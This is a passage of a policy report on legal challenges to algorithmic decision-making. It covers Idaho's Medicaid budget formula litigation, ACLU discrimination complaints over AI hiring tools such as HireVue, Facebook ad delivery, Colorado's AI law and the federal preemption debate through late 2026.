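Eppink questioned officials under oath about how the assessment answers became a dollar figure. Each said that somebody else knew, until "eventually everybody was pointing around in a circle". This is an opposing lawyer's account, but it fits the court's findings about the lack of testing. Eppink told Stanley that testing the formula had probably cost the plaintiffs about $50,000, less than the starting figure for one participant's budget before July 2011. He doubted that state Medicaid programmes would pay for such tests unless lawsuits made their mistakes expensive. In this case the judge ordered Idaho to pay about $400,000 in legal fees. The state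 had asked to exclude the fees for investigating the formula, but the judge included them.

### What due process required

The Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process. Procedural due process means the right to notice, reasons and a fair hearing. The requirement applies only to governments, so people rejected by a private company's software need other grounds to sue, such as discrimination.

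A public benefit counts as property if the law entitles a person to it. The department argued that participants were not entitled to benefits beyond the current year, because it reassessed everyone annually, and that it deprived nobody of anything until it refused a service. The appeals court rejected both arguments in 2015. It held that a state cannot narrow a right by pointing to its own procedure for taking the right away. It also found that the budget effectively capped a person's services, so the loss occurred as soon as the department calculated a lower budget.

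Judge Winmill used the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, to decide how much protection the participants were due. Under this test, a court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk that the procedure will produce a wrong result (and how far extra safeguards would reduce it), and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Nobody disputed that the participants had a great deal at stake. On the risk of error, the judge reasoned that a formula that fails at least one person in ten needs a good appeals process, and Idaho's was poor. A programme manager could raise a budget only for reasons of "health and safety", which neither the legislature nor the department had defined, so she used her own judgement. People she turned down received no reasons. They could go on to a hearing, but the hearing officer could only uphold the decision or send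 it back. In March 2015, 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. When a lawyer asked how the department made sure that people without anyone to help them could appeal, the manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything." The judge thought that written standards would recover at least part of their cost to the government by shortening hearings.

The court also considered the secrecy of the booklet that assessors used to score participants' abilities and behaviour. Assessors added up points across many pages and copied the totals by hand, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could see parts of their booklets but not copy them or use them at a hearing. The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said copying would cause it serious financial loss and that confidentiality stopped people from preparing for the test. Judge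 Winmill took the copyright concern seriously but found that the risk of uncorrected errors outweighed it. He suggested releasing only the necessary pages, under a court order that restricted their use.

His most far-reaching conclusion was that the formula itself was so unreliable that it "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". The state therefore had to make the formula more accurate, as well as write better letters and hold fairer hearings.

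The judge gave the department 90 days to file four plans. It had to let participants see and use the relevant parts of the booklet, find a competent helper for each participant before confirming a cut, define "health and safety", and improve the formula and test it regularly. He did not forbid the state from using a formula to set budgets or say how accurate a formula must be, and he wrote that he was "not requiring perfection". Because the two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix the formula, he told the parties to work out a solution together.

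Judge Winmill dismissed the plaintiffs' claim that the budget limits were discriminatory on their face, and he refused to rule that every cut would put a participant at serious risk of ending up in an institution. The ACLU of Idaho says on its case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, that the court "struck down" the formula. This slightly overstates the outcome, since the department continued to use the formula under restrictions.

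### Ten years without a replacement

The parties settled later in 2016, and the judge approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised to develop a new way of setting budgets and aimed to finish within two years. Until the new method is ready, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have received since 1 July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. This protects participants from the old formula, although a budget set years ago may buy less care today.

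The department chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale after a working group that included the ACLU's lawyers compared three options. An assessor and the participant discuss 49 items and rate each from 0 to 4 for the type of support the participant needs, how often it is needed and how much time it takes each day. The state planned to sort people into levels of need and calculate the cost of a typical package of services for each level.

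In late 2021 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the department to let participants see the assessors' manual. The publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, refused, although it sold the manual on its website. The department asked the court to let it withhold the manual, arguing that its budget letters would already list every rating and explain the scoring.

Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled in August 2023 that the department could not always withhold the manual, because people might need all or part of it once they received notice of a cut (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, *Memorandum Decision and Order*, 2023). The manual explains what assessors should consider when they choose a rating. Without it, she reasoned, the assessment was a "black box", and a participant could not prove that an assessor had applied it wrongly. She did not establish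 a general right to see the manual. She suggested that the parties agree on conditions for disclosure or provide independent assessors who could use the manual to help people appeal. The court confirmed the decision in March 2024.

This victory for openness meant that the department had to start again. The publisher had given notice in April 2023 that it would not renew its contract, and afterwards it would not work with Idaho on terms that let participants see the manual. A state can avoid this by settling who may see an assessment's manual before it signs the contract, but nobody in the Idaho working group seems to have considered this.

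By then the department had already missed a court deadline of June 2022. It blamed conditions attached to federal pandemic funding, which would have required it to run the old and new assessments side by side. In March 2025, Judge Winmill held the department in contempt for deciding on its own to delay instead of asking him for more time (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, *Memorandum Decision and Order*, 2025). He called part of the question "a close call" and acknowledged that the department had made serious efforts. He ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring. The plaintiffs had also asked that, until the replacement was ready, participants get a calculated budget only if they chose to have one. He refused because he thought this would delay the replacement further. After 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when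 supervising complex settlement agreements".

In late 2024 the judge appointed Ruby Moore, who runs a disability rights organisation in Georgia, as special master. A special master is an outside expert who helps the parties carry out a settlement and reports to the court. In September 2025 the state held public sessions on how it would choose another assessment, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). In the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), the state says the court ordered a completely different model and sent the department back to "square one". This omits the publisher's role, since the 2023 ruling would have let Idaho keep the assessment if it gave participants a fair way to challenge the results.

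The delay has also given legislators a reason to cut spending. In 2022 they raised the rates that Idaho pays companies whose staff help disabled people live at home, and some lawmakers say part of the increase was meant for services under the new budget system. In 2026 they cut those rates, by a total of $21.8 million for the year beginning in July, according to the Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026). Supporters of the cut say rates will still be 33 percent higher than four years earlier. Jodi New, who owns one of the companies, used the 2022 increase to raise her staff's pay from $12 to $18 an hour. She said any further cuts would probably force her to close.

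## Algorithms in hiring and housing, and the dispute over federal AI law

People who lose a job or a flat because of a private company's software cannot invoke due process as the Idaho plaintiffs did, so the ACLU relies mostly on discrimination law in those cases. That law forbids employers and landlords to treat people worse because of their race, sex or disability. It also lets plaintiffs challenge disparate impact, where a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effect on a protected group, without having to prove intent.

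Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups take an online test, and 60 pass in one group and 40 in the other. Dividing the lower pass rate by the higher gives about 0.67. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) suggests possible discrimination but doesn't prove it. With only ten applicants in each group, six passes against four would give the same ratio and could easily be due to chance. With 100 in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 tries.

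Once applicants show such a gap, the employer must show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicants can win if another method would serve the employer as well and affect the groups less unequally. The Supreme Court first read this rule into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Congress added it to the statute in 1991.

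The disparate impact doctrine matters for software because it does not require proof of intent, and a developer can build a discriminatory tool without meaning to. A program that learns from past hiring decisions, for example, may pick up a pattern that nobody chose. But a disparate impact claim needs figures on who passed and who failed, which the employer and its supplier hold.

### A video interview at Intuit

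D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman, began working seasonally for the financial software company Intuit in late 2019. In 2024 she applied for a promotion, did a video interview on a platform made by HireVue and was turned down. In March 2025 the ACLU, its Colorado affiliate, the legal nonprofit Public Justice and the law firm Eisenberg & Baum filed a complaint on her behalf against both companies. The complaint went to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, according to Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025).

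According to the *Complaint of Discrimination*, D.K. earned a bonus every year and rose to a job advising a team of about 400 tax associates. Her one weak score came from Intuit software that checked how closely she followed a script on customer calls. She and her manager concluded that it was misinterpreting her deaf accent and wrongly marking her down for departing from the script. Intuit did not change the software and moved her from phone calls to text chat. In 2023 she warned the chair of the company's accessibility team that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants.

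Her manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion to seasonal manager. She knew that HireVue did not subtitle everything its recorded interviewer said, so she asked Intuit for a human captioner. Intuit told her instead to turn on the subtitles in HireVue's software. When she opened the interview, she found no such option and had to rely on the Chrome browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated words. The assessment took about three hours and included about a dozen video questions, mostly about how she would handle management problems.

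Intuit rejected her in August 2024. In September she received an email advising her to give "more concise and direct answers", adapt her communication style to different audiences and "practice active listening".

Her lawyers argue that the software probably scored her badly because it could not understand her. HireVue's platform can transcribe an applicant's spoken answers, use a language model to interpret the transcript and then score the result against the skills the job requires. An error in the transcript would affect both the interpretation and the score. The lawyers cite a 2024 study in the journal *The Laryngoscope*, which found that several speech recognition systems performed ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, getting half their words wrong on average. They also cite studies that found higher error rates for Black, Latino and Indigenous speakers, but no test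 of HireVue's own system.

The evidence for the different parts of the complaint varies a great deal.

| Allegation | Support offered |
|---|---|
| Intuit did not provide a human captioner | D.K.'s account of her request and Intuit's reply |
| HireVue's software had no subtitle option | D.K.'s own experience |
| The software misheard her and lowered her score | Research on other systems, and her trouble with Intuit's call software |
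| HireVue's analysis produced the feedback email | The return address and the generic wording |
| The people hired were not deaf or Indigenous | "Information and belief" |
| HireVue's technology has a disparate impact by race | "Information and belief", and research on other systems |

D.K.'s lawyers also claim, on "information and belief," that Intuit interviews applicants for many other jobs this way and continues to reject qualified people as a result. Lawyers use that phrase for things their client thinks are true but cannot yet prove.

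They invoke Title VII, Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). The ADA probably gives them their strongest claim. It requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants, and it restricts tests that screen out a person because of a disability. D.K. can therefore make her disability claim without pass rates for a whole group, but she needs those rates or similar evidence for her race claim.

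Both companies called the complaint meritless. Intuit said it offers reasonable accommodations to all applicants, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI-based assessment in this interview. If HireVue is right, no software scored her answers, and most of the argument about speech recognition fails. The captioning claim would remain, since it does not depend on how she was judged. No ruling or settlement has become public. Federal law bars the EEOC from publicising a charge, so the matter could end without an announcement.

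Ten months earlier, in May 2024, the ACLU had tried a different approach, asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, to investigate the consulting firm Aon over three hiring tools: a personality questionnaire, an automated video interview and a set of cognitive games. Aon had marketed its assessments as free of bias. The ACLU alleged that the questionnaire measured traits such as liveliness and emotional awareness, which overlap with signs of autism and depression, and that the games risked screening out applicants by race. Aon replied that its assessments follow legal and professional guidelines and that employers use them alongside other checks.

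A complaint about advertising avoids one difficulty of D.K.'s case. The ACLU has to show only that Aon made claims it could not support, not why an employer rejected a particular person. However, the FTC can choose whether to act and does not have to respond to the ACLU.

### Who sees an advertisement

People can also miss out on a job or a flat because they are never shown the advertisement. Facebook once let advertisers choose their audience by sex, age and postcode, and by interests that closely correlated with race. In September 2018 the ACLU, the Communications Workers of America and the law firm Outten & Golden filed EEOC charges against Facebook and ten employers, alleging that the employers had used these settings to show job advertisements only to men. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others had brought separate suits over housing, jobs and credit.

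Facebook settled all of these cases in March 2019 for just under $5 million. It agreed to build a separate system for US housing, job and credit advertisements. Advertisers using that system could not target by age, sex or postcode and had to cover a radius of at least 15 miles. Facebook also agreed to stop using those characteristics in a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and to let anyone search all current housing advertisements.

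The settlement dealt mainly with the choices advertisers make. But an advertiser's budget rarely reaches everyone in the chosen audience, so Facebook's delivery algorithm selects who sees the advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond to it. If women have clicked more often on advertisements for cashiers, the algorithm may show the next one mostly to women, even when the employer targeted everyone.

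Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested this in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). They bought job advertisements and gave Facebook the same audience settings for each. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, those for supermarket cashiers one that was 85 percent female, and those for taxi companies one that was 75 percent Black. Limits on targeting could not have prevented these differences, because they did not come from the audience settings.

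In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over housing advertisements and settled the same day. Meta agreed to drop the tool for finding similar users and to build a system that compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with the audience the advertiser chose, by sex and estimated race, and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. A year later a California appeals court ruled in *Liapes v. Facebook* that federal law did not shield the company from a claim that its own tools had kept insurance advertisements from women and older people. The ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether Facebook had discriminated.

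Organisations other than the ACLU brought the leading case on tenant screening, in which companies score rental applicants for landlords. Black and Hispanic renters with housing vouchers sued SafeRent Solutions in Massachusetts, alleging that its score gave too much weight to credit history and ignored the vouchers, which guarantee much of the rent. SafeRent denied wrongdoing and settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million. It also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless independent experts approved a new score.

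### The argument that Colorado compelled discrimination

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close charges based only on disparate impact. The president cannot repeal Title VII, so applicants may still sue at their own expense. D.K.'s complaint seems to fall outside the EEOC's instruction because it also alleges a refused accommodation.

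Colorado was the first state to try to fill the gap. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, required companies that develop or use AI for decisions such as hiring, lending and college admissions to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". It exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in April 2026, before the law took effect, arguing in part that Colorado was forcing developers to promote the state's views on racial justice. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists six constitutional claims in the case, *xAI v. Weiser*.

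Fifteen days later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The department reasoned that any AI system will produce some unequal results, and that a company liable for them will adjust the system by race and sex until they disappear. In the department's view, the state would then be compelling the discrimination it claimed to forbid. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* notes that the department opposed liability based on "statistics alone". The department also objected to the exemption for diversity.

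Whether this argument works depends on how companies would respond to a disparity. An employer that finds its software mishears accents can stop scoring speech for everyone, without treating anyone differently by race. But employers do face pressure to even out results by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam because of its racial results. The exemption looks harder to defend than the duty of care, since it openly permits some discrimination in the name of diversity. The department's position is also hard to reconcile with its 2022 settlement, under which Meta estimates the race of its users and adjusts what they see.

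No court has ruled on any of this. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved Colorado's agreement not to enforce the law until the court decided xAI's request to block it. Colorado repealed and replaced the law on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). In July a federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out the repealed version, Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

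The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, writes that it is narrower than the first law but still covers tools that only assist a decision about a job, a home or a loan, if the output makes a real difference. A company must give notice that it uses such a tool. After a rejection, it must describe in plain language what part the tool played, and the applicant may ask to correct inaccurate personal data.

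These rights would have helped D.K. only partly. She would have learned whether software had scored her interview, which HireVue disputes. She might have been able to challenge a garbled transcript as inaccurate data, but not the score that came from it, because the law does not let people correct scores, predictions or opinions.

Colorado's attorney general published draft rules in October and said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that this promise was not binding and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first obligations take effect.

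The April court order, which also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, may give companies a longer reprieve. As worded, it bars the attorney general from pursuing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to make that request, and the docket showed no such request by mid-November. Therefore, nobody will probably be able to punish violations of Colorado's law at the start of the new year.

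### Whether states may regulate at all

The ACLU wants Congress to require what Colorado's first law attempted. It asks for bias testing before and during a tool's use, notice to the people being assessed, and rights they can enforce. It supports the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024 and again in December 2025. The bill would require independent audits, let people sue, and ban AI tools that discriminate in important decisions, including through disparate impact. In answers the ACLU (2026) published in January, its lawyers stressed that existing discrimination law applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. New rules would mainly help people find out that a program was involved.

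Congress has spent more effort on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That November, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Congress dropped a preemption measure from the annual defence bill in early December, and later that month Trump issued an executive order seeking a national framework. States kept legislating, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

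Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot build one product to suit 50 sets of rules. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter to Congress, asks for temporary, targeted preemption while Congress writes a lasting law, and warns that fragmented rules threaten national security. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, also think regulating AI is Congress's job, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. That reasoning is strong for the most powerful models but weaker for a video interview in Denver, since states have long had their own laws on job and housing discrimination.

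In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the most serious attempt at a compromise. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

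The ACLU opposed the draft the day it appeared. It warned that the draft could wipe out privacy and anti-discrimination rules as well as safety laws. Jina John, its senior policy counsel, said that efforts to protect people from AI's harms had come largely from governors and state legislatures, not Congress or the president. The organisation has reason to value state law, having used an Illinois statute to win nationwide limits on Clearview.

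How accurate that warning is depends on what counts as "development". A rule requiring employers to tell applicants about their software concerns the use of a model, so the draft might not block it. A rule requiring HireVue to test its speech recognition on deaf speakers looks much more like regulation of development. Testing by the supplier is also the more useful protection, because few employers could examine the software themselves.

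Like the ACLU, groups representing industry, civil society and labour objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A coalition argued in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) that Congress could pass the draft's worthwhile parts without a ban on state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for advanced AI, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good unless Congress fixed it.

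On September 15 the ACLU (2026) urged senators to block a narrower proposal, Section 509 of a cryptocurrency bill called the Clarity Act. The section would let companies seek waivers from financial regulators' rules for "AI test projects". According to the ACLU, a company could then test products that make lending or housing decisions without explaining rejections or considering the potential for discrimination. John said that companies should not use Americans as "guinea pigs".

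As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither a general preemption law nor the AI Civil Rights Act. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what the Democrats would do about AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on the subject. President Trump can veto what they pass. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster, since Democrats gained full control of six more state governments.
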